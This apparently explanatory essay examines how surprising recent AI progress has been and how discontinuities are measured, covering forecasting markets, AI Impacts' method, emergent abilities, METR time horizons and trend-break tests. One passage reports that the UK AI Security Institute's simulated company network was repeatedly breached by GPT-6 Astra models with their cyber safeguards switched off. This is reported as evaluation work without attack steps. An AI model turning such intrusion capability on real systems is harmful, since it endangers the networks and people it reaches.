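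There were more general signs that AI was getting better at mathematics. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August.

It is not known whether the panel's experts responded to any of this. The panel did not repeat a question until its eighth survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. That question came from the first survey, and the Millennium question, which came from the second, was not repeated. The panel's surprise therefore can't be divided into steps. An expert who had given 10% for 2027, ignored the prize rules and heard no relevant news would have given about 6% just before the announcement.

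### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, has four tiers of difficulty, and the panel's forecast covers only Tiers 1–3. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on those tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. About 23% of the experts expected at least 90%.

Tier 4 is harder, and a professor or postdoctoral researcher spent several weeks devising each problem. When the panel answered the Millennium question, AI could solve less than 10% of Tier 4, and several members gave this as a reason for doubt. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

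A system that can solve nearly all of Tier 4 would probably also score above 75% on the easier tiers, about four years ahead of the panel's median. But that is an inference from one test to another, and the panel's forecast should be judged on Tiers 1–3.

For Tier 4 there is a forecast from the same year. In both February and May, traders on Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026. The middle of their forecast rose from about 64% to 68% between those months, but all 4.6 bits of surprise came after the May forecast. This is a clearer case of late surprise than Navier–Stokes, because traders with play money at stake were still revising their forecast.

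A change to the test explains part of it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath in June, removing seven of the 50 Tier 4 problems and correcting twelve. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong in the old version, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 62%. Some of the corrections were probably minor, so the real limit may have been higher. The market's rules allow for a revised version of similar difficulty, so traders were also forecasting how Epoch AI would repair its test. Metaculus also asked about the best Tier 4 score before September 2026, but annulled that part of the question.

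### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

Yudkowsky remarked that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, traces this to a Metaculus question whose central estimate was 2035 a few days before the announcement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the same question's estimate was in the 2040s as recently as July. A very small Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, provides another record. The table lists these forecasts in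 order, along with an estimate by the mathematician Terence Tao and one from a Metaculus question about all the remaining Millennium problems.

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manifold | 14% chance of a proof by 2028 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus, all remaining problems | December 2059 |
| February 2026 | Manifold | 25% chance of a proof by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus, Riemann question | 2040s |
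| October 2026 | Terence Tao | 2050 |
| November 2026 | Metaculus, Riemann question | 2035 |

Yudkowsky's remark is accurate, but it leaves out that the forecast had already moved by at least five years in four months. Forecasters had noticed that AI was improving but had not adjusted their forecasts nearly enough. On Manifold, the chance of a proof by people and AI working together rose from 8% to 20% between October and February, so 1.3 bits of surprise arrived nine months early. The market had about 20 traders and very little play money, so one person could have caused that rise.

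The 2035 figure also exaggerates how unprepared people were. Mowshowitz points out that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the median includes opinions from before the summer. He assumes the real expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, but still much later than 2026.

For a rough figure in bits, suppose forecasters thought a proof was equally likely in each year that the problem stayed open. A median nine years away then means a 7.4% chance per year and about 0.8% in any 40 days, or 6.9 bits of surprise. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance that an effort of a particular size would produce a proof within 40 days, so a proof would carry 11 bits of surprise. Claude also called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. It later recognised that its biggest error was overlooking that people are more likely to ask about a proof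 within 40 days if somebody may already have one.

The public evidence had been mixed. In August, Anthropic asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis and reported that it failed but proved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week before. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that each solved a well-known open problem, including one on a weaker version of the hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result OpenAI announced that day and ends with the proof on 16 November, 41 days later. An expert could therefore have known one of the proof's starting points for almost six weeks and still been surprised. Tao's estimate of 2050 probably came after the October release.

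Some commentators concluded from the early date that the problem must have been easier than people thought. Häggström quotes a reply by Nate Soares, who works on the risks of advanced AI. Soares accepted that explanation but added that much more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected. If he is right, forecasters who are surprised over a long horizon because they misjudged a problem's difficulty still have reason to revise other forecasts.

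P versus NP, one of the Millennium problems, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week, the price on a real-money prediction market for an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thinks that 5% was too low and that the rise was an overreaction. In Augenblick and Rabin's terms, the movement was at least 0.45² = 0.20, while the uncertainty rose from 0.05 to about 0.25 instead of falling. Important news can cause a swing like this in a coherent forecaster's estimate on a single question, so it would take many such swings to show that traders overreact.

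## Discontinuity as a departure from the past trend

AI Impacts, the group behind the large expert surveys, has also measured jumps in technology without asking anyone for a probability. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) compares each new record with the trend in earlier records. A discontinuity is a record far above that trend, and its size is how many years ahead of the trend it came. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the record clearly departed from an established trend. If the earlier data are so sparse or noisy that many lines would fit them, a departure from any one line is weak evidence of a jump.

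Innovation researchers often use "technological discontinuity" differently, to mean any important invention or one that starts a new paradigm, as *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) explains. Such an invention need not lift any metric above its trend. For example, AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to even ten years of progress at the past rate in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived.

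### How the method works

According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies in which progress might have jumped, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They never finished investigating around fifty of them. For the others, they looked for a metric with historical data. A better cotton gin, for instance, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, what the cleaning costs or how many workers get hurt. The researchers chose between such metrics largely based on which records they could find.

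For each new record, they then decided what trend the earlier records had followed. They assumed a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly showed something else, and leaned towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. They also chose the starting date by judgement. If a metric was flat until 1967 and then rose steeply, they might start the trend in 1967. They kept the old trend after a single jump and moved to a faster one only after two fast records in a row. They calculated the past rate using only the first and last points of the chosen period.

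The last step converts the excess into years:

size = (new record − previous record) / past yearly rate − years since the previous record

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. That is 100 years' worth of progress at the previous rate, made in five years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses the logarithms of the records.

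The result depends heavily on the past rate. Suppose the top rating of chess programs has been rising by 50 points a year, and a new program beats a record set only days earlier by 250 points. The jump equals 250/50 = 5 years of progress. If ratings had recently been rising by 100 points a year, and the researchers used only those recent years to calculate the rate, the same jump would equal only 2.5 years. The choice of rate matters for AI now. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the growth in AI scores sped up by 90% in 2024, so a given jump equals about half as many years of progress at the newer rate.

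Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in one step has a discontinuity of zero. Yet people who had watched it stand still would probably have stopped expecting progress, so the step would greatly surprise them.

### What AI Impacts found

The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, which came from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a large, robust discontinuity.

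| Event | Metric | Years early |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
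| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | About 130 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

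The other 53 events produced smaller or less robust discontinuities. Katja Grace, who judged which discontinuities were robust, writes in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* that she expects errors in the details but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

Years are an awkward unit for measuring discontinuities when earlier progress was very slow. In 1876 Rouen Cathedral became the tallest freestanding structure then standing by less than four metres, yet the method puts it about 300 years ahead of the past trend. The Eiffel Tower was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for those still standing in 1889. Grace did not count the Rouen result or the 10,000-year figure as robust.

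When progress is fast, hardly anything can qualify as a discontinuity. On METR's original seven-month doubling trend for the length of tasks AI can complete, a single model would have to multiply the record by more than 100,000 to be a ten-year discontinuity. A commenter on a post about AI Impacts' work calculated that a secret project spending a trillion dollars on AI, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. AI Impacts would not have listed it even as a moderate discontinuity.

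Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation had a ten-year discontinuity. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, where AI Impacts had earlier pointed to a jump of a little over five years in 2007. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, for which the researchers had only two years of earlier results to extrapolate from. These findings rule out jumps worth decades of progress, but AI developers and regulators would care about much smaller ones.

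Discontinuities also tended to accompany sharp changes in growth rate. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had such a change, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 material and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar combination in AI, where models trained to reason at length brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. If the pattern holds, someone surprised by a jump should expect progress to stay fast rather than return to the old rate.

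### Discontinuities as a base rate

Judging whether a surprise reflects a jump requires knowing how often jumps happen. AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. It warns that this rate is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general, because the researchers sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

The rate of discontinuities in the same data also differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per year or per data point. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large, robust discontinuity each year, but 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities. Suppose an AI metric gets four new records a year for five years. The yearly rate implies a 0.5% chance of at least one large, robust discontinuity in that time, while the rate per data point implies about 25%. Historical records often came decades apart, so we can't tell from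 these data which rate suits a field where they come every few months.

The number of large discontinuities also varied with the type of metric. Sixteen of the trends measured a desirable feature of a product that was not its whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. These trends had 32 large discontinuities. Six trends measured something closer to a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, and had none. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that jumps are rarer in what developers mainly want to improve.

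Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, research effort and data that go into them. It cites AI Impacts for the claim that such jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard. However, AI Impacts measured progress over calendar time, while DeepMind's assumption is about progress relative to inputs. Some historical jumps came from sudden increases in spending and might not count as jumps relative to spending, so the historical rate may be too high for DeepMind's purpose. But calendar time is the relevant measure for people worried about having too little time to react, and DeepMind expects that automated AI research could well cause a large jump by that measure.

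In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably had not been thinking about discontinuities. Relying mostly on their Wikipedia entries, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed "big", which is 24% of the 50 technologies. If about a third of those twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, that leaves four in 50, which Sempere rounds to 10%.

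To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured how long the big discontinuities took to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. The average wait, excluding printing, was 88 years, which implies roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has a discontinuity at all. Multiplying by 10% gives 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' figure. This agreement gives the figure limited support, because Sempere took the one-third from AI Impacts' results and the wait depends on the choice to start in 1750. The average wait was 1,055 years when counted from the first mention of each technology, with printing included.

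An AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists in a comment. Seven of the technologies that Sempere thought plausibly had a big discontinuity were also in AI Impacts' investigation, which had confirmed large, robust discontinuities in three of them. That is 43%, somewhat above Sempere's one-third, but seven cases are too few to show that the rates differ. The researcher also pointed out that a broad category such as robotics contains many technologies and so has many chances to include a jump. The rate for any single technology should therefore be lower.

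For AI, Sempere raised the estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity, with about a 2% chance each year of it happening if there is to be one, and admitted that the adjustment was not principled. In the earlier table of explanations for a surprising milestone, the surprise raised the probability of a jump from 5% to 19%. The general rate of 0.1% a year gives a starting probability of 0.5% over five years, which the same surprise would raise to only about 2%. Sempere's figures for AI give 3% over five years, which would rise to about 12%. These figures cover only discontinuities worth at least a century of progress, so the chance of a smaller jump must be higher.

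Benchmark records give a more direct base rate for AI. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,552 improvements to the best score on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021. They modelled how the size of an improvement changes as records accumulate and concluded that sudden large improvements are unlikely but possible. About one improvement in fifty would be ten times the typical size. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, which made long-run trends hard to establish, and the data end before ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in almost the same words, apparently from this analysis, and calls the evidence highly limited.

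### Describing a curve or imitating a forecaster

One objection to the method came from inside AI Impacts. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020) recalls that the researchers disagreed about whether they were trying to describe how a metric changed or to find out how wrong someone extrapolating the trend at the time would have been. The calculation is usually the same for both, because the trend was clear and a forecaster would have drawn the same line that a historian draws now.

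A jump's departure from the past trend can differ from how surprising it was at the time, because later data can change which trend seems right. Between 1841 and 1909, the speed of the fastest Atlantic liners rose from about 11 knots to about 26, and in 1919 the first non-stop flight averaged 106 knots. Korzekwa explains that people at the time could not tell whether ship speeds were growing linearly or exponentially, but later voyages showed that the growth was linear. AI Impacts reports that the flight came 351 years early, based on a linear trend. An exponential curve through the same two ship speeds puts it only about 100 years early. AI Impacts' rule is to prefer the exponential in ambiguous cases, so hindsight seems to have influenced its choice of the linear trend.

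The two readings differ even more for the transatlantic telegraph. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed at which a 140-character message could cross the ocean. Until 1858 messages went by ship, and the record had risen from about 11 to 14 knots in 15 years, or 0.21 knots a year. The first cable raised it to about 455 knots. At the old rate, that gain of 441 knots would have taken nearly 2,090 years, and subtracting the two years since the last record gives roughly the reported 2,085 years.

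A message from Queen Victoria took more than sixteen hours to transmit over that cable, which failed after six weeks. For the next eight years messages went by ship again, but the record stayed at 455 knots. For the second cable, AI Impacts took the past rate to be the average from 1841 to 1858, which was about 26 knots a year because it included the jump. A forecaster who knew only this curve would have expected about 660 knots in 1866. The second cable reached about 35,000 knots, so by this method it came 1,335 years early, almost as large a discontinuity as the first.

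Hardly anyone who followed telegraphy would have made that forecast. The second cable performed about as well as other good cables of its day, so the speed of a working one was predictable. Korzekwa thinks a forecaster in the early 1860s would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working, and when someone would pay for another expedition. An attempt in 1865 failed when the cable snapped in mid-ocean. Someone who then gave a 50% chance to a working cable by the end of 1866 would have had one bit of surprise when it came. The figure of 1,335 years correctly describes the record but greatly overstates how surprised a well-informed person would have been.

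Intercontinental missiles are similar. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it needs a starting speed of roughly 7,000 knots or more to cross the Atlantic. The first one to do so was bound to beat the aeroplane record by a huge margin. AI Impacts notes that someone watching rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump, because rockets were improving faster than planes and would eventually have the range. The 500-year figure measures the surprise of a forecaster who knows the record for crossing the Atlantic but nothing about rockets.

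Real forecasters can also have less data than the curve is based on. Builders in different parts of the world set records for bridges and towers, and Korzekwa doubts that anyone at the time had all the data that AI Impacts later assembled. A commenter on Sempere's post went further and called the idea of continuity almost useless for thinking about AI risk, because a few specialists may watch a number climb steadily while everyone else notices nothing until the effects arrive. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was abrupt for the large groups that had to respond to it, and gave the example of European ships as seen from Tokugawa Japan.

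AI Impacts chose to focus on description. Korzekwa says this lets other researchers reuse the results, makes technologies easier to compare, and avoids having to guess what an imaginary person would have predicted before the invention of nuclear weapons. Korzekwa accepts that some results, like the second telegraph cable's, may mislead people who want to forecast.

The method still relies on a forecaster's perspective in two ways. The researchers generally reassessed the trend at each new record using the data up to that point, as a forecaster would, rather than the whole curve, which a historian could use. They also defined robustness partly by surprise. AI Impacts explains that many discontinuities are "unsurprising because the data should have left much uncertainty about the best trend", and a researcher used judgement to remove these from the robust list. The list of ten therefore depends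 on how uncertain a present-day researcher thought a reader of each graph should have been.

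## How the metric, the scale and the statistical test change the answer

The size of the discontinuity AI Impacts found for the first non-stop transatlantic flight depended heavily on whether the researchers assumed linear or exponential growth in ship speeds. Similarly, the choices of metric, scale and statistical test can each change whether a graph of AI progress seems to show a jump.

### What a change of scale preserves

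In mathematics, a function has a jump at a point if it approaches one value from the left and a different value from the right. Rescaling the function's values with a continuous, strictly increasing function, such as a logarithm, can change the size of a jump but can't remove it, because different values stay different. It also can't create a jump where there was none.

Steepness, by contrast, depends on the scale. The slope of the rescaled curve is the original slope multiplied by g′(y), so the choice of g can make any stretch of the curve steeper or flatter. Any continuous, strictly increasing curve even becomes a straight line on some scale.

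In this invented example, a company releases a model every six months, and researchers record the longest programming task each one can complete.

| Model | Minutes | Logarithm (base 2) | Completes a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | No |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 32 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 64 | 6 | Yes |
| 6 | 128 | 7 | Yes |

Measured in minutes, progress accelerates, with gains rising from 4 to 64. On the logarithmic scale, progress is steady. On the pass/fail scale, the first four models fail and the fifth succeeds. The pass/fail scale is discontinuous between 59 and 60 minutes, so it can create a jump that the underlying ability doesn't have. It can also hide a jump, because the last column would look the same if the sixth model had managed 2,000 minutes.

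No finite set of measurements can prove that a true jump occurred. Sloping lines and steps would both fit the six points perfectly, and testing more often narrows the gaps between measurements without closing them. If a score goes from 20 to 80 between two tests three months apart, it either jumped or rose at an average rate of 240 points a year, and people who have to respond would probably be equally alarmed by both. The mathematical definition of a jump therefore has little practical use for AI. A graph of the best score so far always consists of steps, because companies release models one at a time. Researchers have to ask whether a step is large compared with a baseline, and the answer depends on the scale.

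Percentage scores also distort comparisons between gains because they have a floor and a ceiling. On MMLU, random guessing scores 25%, and errors in about 6.5% of the questions make it almost impossible to score much above 93%, according to Understanding AI. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. The second gain is 3.8 points, about an eleventh of the first. One can adjust for the limits by converting each score to f, the fraction of the way it lies from 25% to 93.5%, and plotting ln(f/(1 − f)). The first gain is then 3.1 units and the second 0.8, about a quarter of the first, so much of the apparent slowdown came from the ceiling.

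### Emergent abilities

The best-known dispute about scale began in 2022 with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Jason Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They plotted scores against the computing power used to train each model. On tasks such as three-digit addition, scores stayed near zero or chance across a wide range of models and then rose steeply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities just by extrapolating from the smaller models.

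Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jump often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write), and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. If only fully correct answers count, steady improvement on each token looks like almost no progress followed by a sudden gain.

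When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, instead of marking whole answers right or wrong, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly. Small test sets also made progress look sudden, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will usually score zero on a hundred questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two ways of scoring, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

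This shows that the abruptness depended on the scoring, but not that partial credit is the right way to score. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, and someone who needs correct sums will see an abrupt change. Partial credit is more useful for prediction, because a forecaster who sees per-digit accuracy, p, rising can work out when whole-answer accuracy, p^10, will start to rise quickly, while one who sees only whole-answer scores will be surprised.

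Later work found apparent jumps that a change of scoring does not explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), reported that on some tasks models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained several small models of each size, differing only in their random starting values, and found that some learned the task while others did not. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one model of each size could easily have seen a jump.

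In 2026 the argument moved to METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula behind the usual estimate:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t minutes, α measures the model's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t that makes the right-hand side zero, so its logarithm is α/β.

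The formula assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. Within the 2-to-30-minute range, a small improvement can look like a sudden jump. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability directly, after rescaling, the result was almost identical to METR's graph, so the overall trend still holds.

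### A test network that no model could break, until two always did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a pass/fail result of this kind on 1 December 2026. It had built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, to test whether AI models can break into a well-defended system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, whereas GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's record as 12 out of 12.

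Twelve successes in a row suggest a true success rate of at least 78%, because a less reliable model would manage them less than 5% of the time. If an attack had 20 steps that all had to work, a 78% chance of success would require 98.8% reliability on each step. A model with 80% reliability on each step would complete the attack about once in 87 tries and would probably fail 12 times in a row. So results can jump from no successes to all successes even if the older model could already do each step most of the time. But the failure rate per step in this example falls from 20% to 1.2%, a large improvement on any reasonable scale.

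A graded test gives a less dramatic result. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports testing GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on 226 hacking challenges. The older model, Sol, solved 34 (15%), and Astra solved 86 (38%). Irregular calls this a sharp increase, but judging whether it was faster than the trend would require scores for several earlier models on the same challenges.

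Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected its network to hold out "for a lot longer". This is evidence of surprise, but "a lot longer" is too vague to measure how large the surprise was.

### How a statistical test finds a trend break

A trend break is a point after which data depart from the earlier trend. To look for one, a researcher first fits a single line to all the data:

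y = a + bt

The next step is to fit a line that can change slope at some date c:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − c)

Before c the last term is zero, and after c the slope is b + d. Adding a constant that applies only after c lets the line jump at c as well. A computer tries many values of c and keeps the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The bent line can never fit worse than the straight one, because d can always be zero. A commenter makes this point in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, where the original poster had proposed to find out whether the change was real by checking which line fitted better. A fair comparison has to penalise the extra parameters. One common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

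BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and k is the number of parameters. The better curve is the one with the lower BIC. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, c and d, so its better fit has to outweigh an extra penalty of 2 ln(n).

For the six invented models, the result of this test depends on the scale. In minutes, the squared errors add up to about 2,020 for the straight line and 37 for the best bent line, which changes slope between the fourth and fifth models. The improvement is 6 ln(2,020/37), or about 24, against a penalty of 3.6, so the test finds a clear break. On the logarithmic scale, one straight line fits perfectly, so the test finds no break. The test is working properly in both cases, because steady doubling is not a straight line in minutes.

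With few data points, the bent line must fit much better to overcome the penalty. It must reduce the squared errors by 45% when there are six points, 33% when there are 13 and 20% when there are 30. METR's first hint that time horizons had started growing faster in 2024 was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

The test also assumes that the errors are independent, roughly equal in size and scattered around straight lines, which is often untrue of AI data. Two models built from the same pretrained network tend to fall on the same side of the line, so they provide less evidence than two unrelated models. Searching for the best break date also makes it more likely that a break will improve the fit by chance, and counting the date as one parameter only partly corrects for this. With six points, the BIC is only a rough guide because its derivation assumes a large sample.

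Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration used a stricter method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics tests. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on individual measures. This is strong evidence that progress got faster, but much weaker evidence that the change came at a single moment.

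The fourth measure, based on a programming test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break in the trend.

A statistical test can compare only the curves that researchers include in it. In early 2026 a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would level off. The next model released was well above their curve, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts. It was reasonable to think growth would level off, but the data gave little indication of when that would start.

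The same problem affects METR's study of Anthropic, which found that progress had roughly doubled in speed. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump in level with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted the data quite well. In this fit, progress still sped up, but part of the rise came from a single model.

### Time or computing power

Most graphs of AI progress have the release date on the horizontal axis. Replacing the date with training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) can create or remove a break. Suppose a score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If a company increases its compute fourfold each year, the score rises by about 6 points a year. If the company then starts increasing it tenfold each year, the score rises by 10 points a year. This change appears as a clear break when the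 score is plotted against the date, but not when it is plotted against the logarithm of compute.

If a company discovers a training method that gets 10 more points from the same compute, the score jumps on a graph against compute. But if the company uses the method to train more cheaply, the trend over time might not change.

The horizontal scale also affects how abrupt progress looks. Wei and colleagues plotted compute on a logarithmic axis, which makes even a score that rises in direct proportion to compute look abrupt. Such a score would go from 0.08 to 0.8, 8 and 80 over three equal steps along the axis, each a tenfold increase in compute.

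Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted benchmark scores both from compute and from release dates. Predicting from compute is now difficult for outsiders because companies often keep their compute figures secret. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's loss data but wanted to see the same graph with compute on the horizontal axis. Companies also use compute for pretraining, later training and answering questions, so there is more than one kind to count.

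Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes this as contrary to the industry's intuition. Someone who had assumed much larger training runs would have underestimated how much progress came from better methods.

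### What the current series show

The main series disagree about whether AI progress has sped up, and when.

| Series | Change | Date of the change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 | 2024 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best score | 90% faster | April 2024 |
| Anthropic's best scores on that index | About twice as fast | Late 2025 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fall went from 0.022 to 0.156 a year | February 2026 |
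| Google DeepMind's internal index | None | |

Even the result in the first row depends on the method. The halved doubling time means progress became 100% faster, but Epoch AI estimated only a 40% acceleration in the same measure, starting in October 2024. The difference probably comes from fitting lines to different periods.

The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR's figures for human working time are uncertain, because engineers typically made only about four attempts at each task, and METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in these figures could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. On a logarithmic scale, such an error moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in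 every version of the analysis.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. If so, the model would be closer to the trend if scores were plotted against compute instead of time. The steady index does not contradict the other rows, because it covers only one company's models, and nostalgebraist found that companies sped up at different times.

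People who accept the same index can still disagree about whether a new score is a jump. In December, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model had scored 186.3 on its version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 described this as a significant leap over Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Fable 5.2 had scored 179.4, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026). A commenter there replied that the new score was on trend, because the pace of improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 already implied about 185 by mid-November. The new score was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2's but only about 1.3 points above that extrapolation.

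### Why loss and capability can move differently

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows the largest break by far. To calculate it, researchers give a model a text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities, as Raschka explains, so it is the model's average surprisal in natural units instead of bits. A loss of 0.9 is about 1.3 bits per token.

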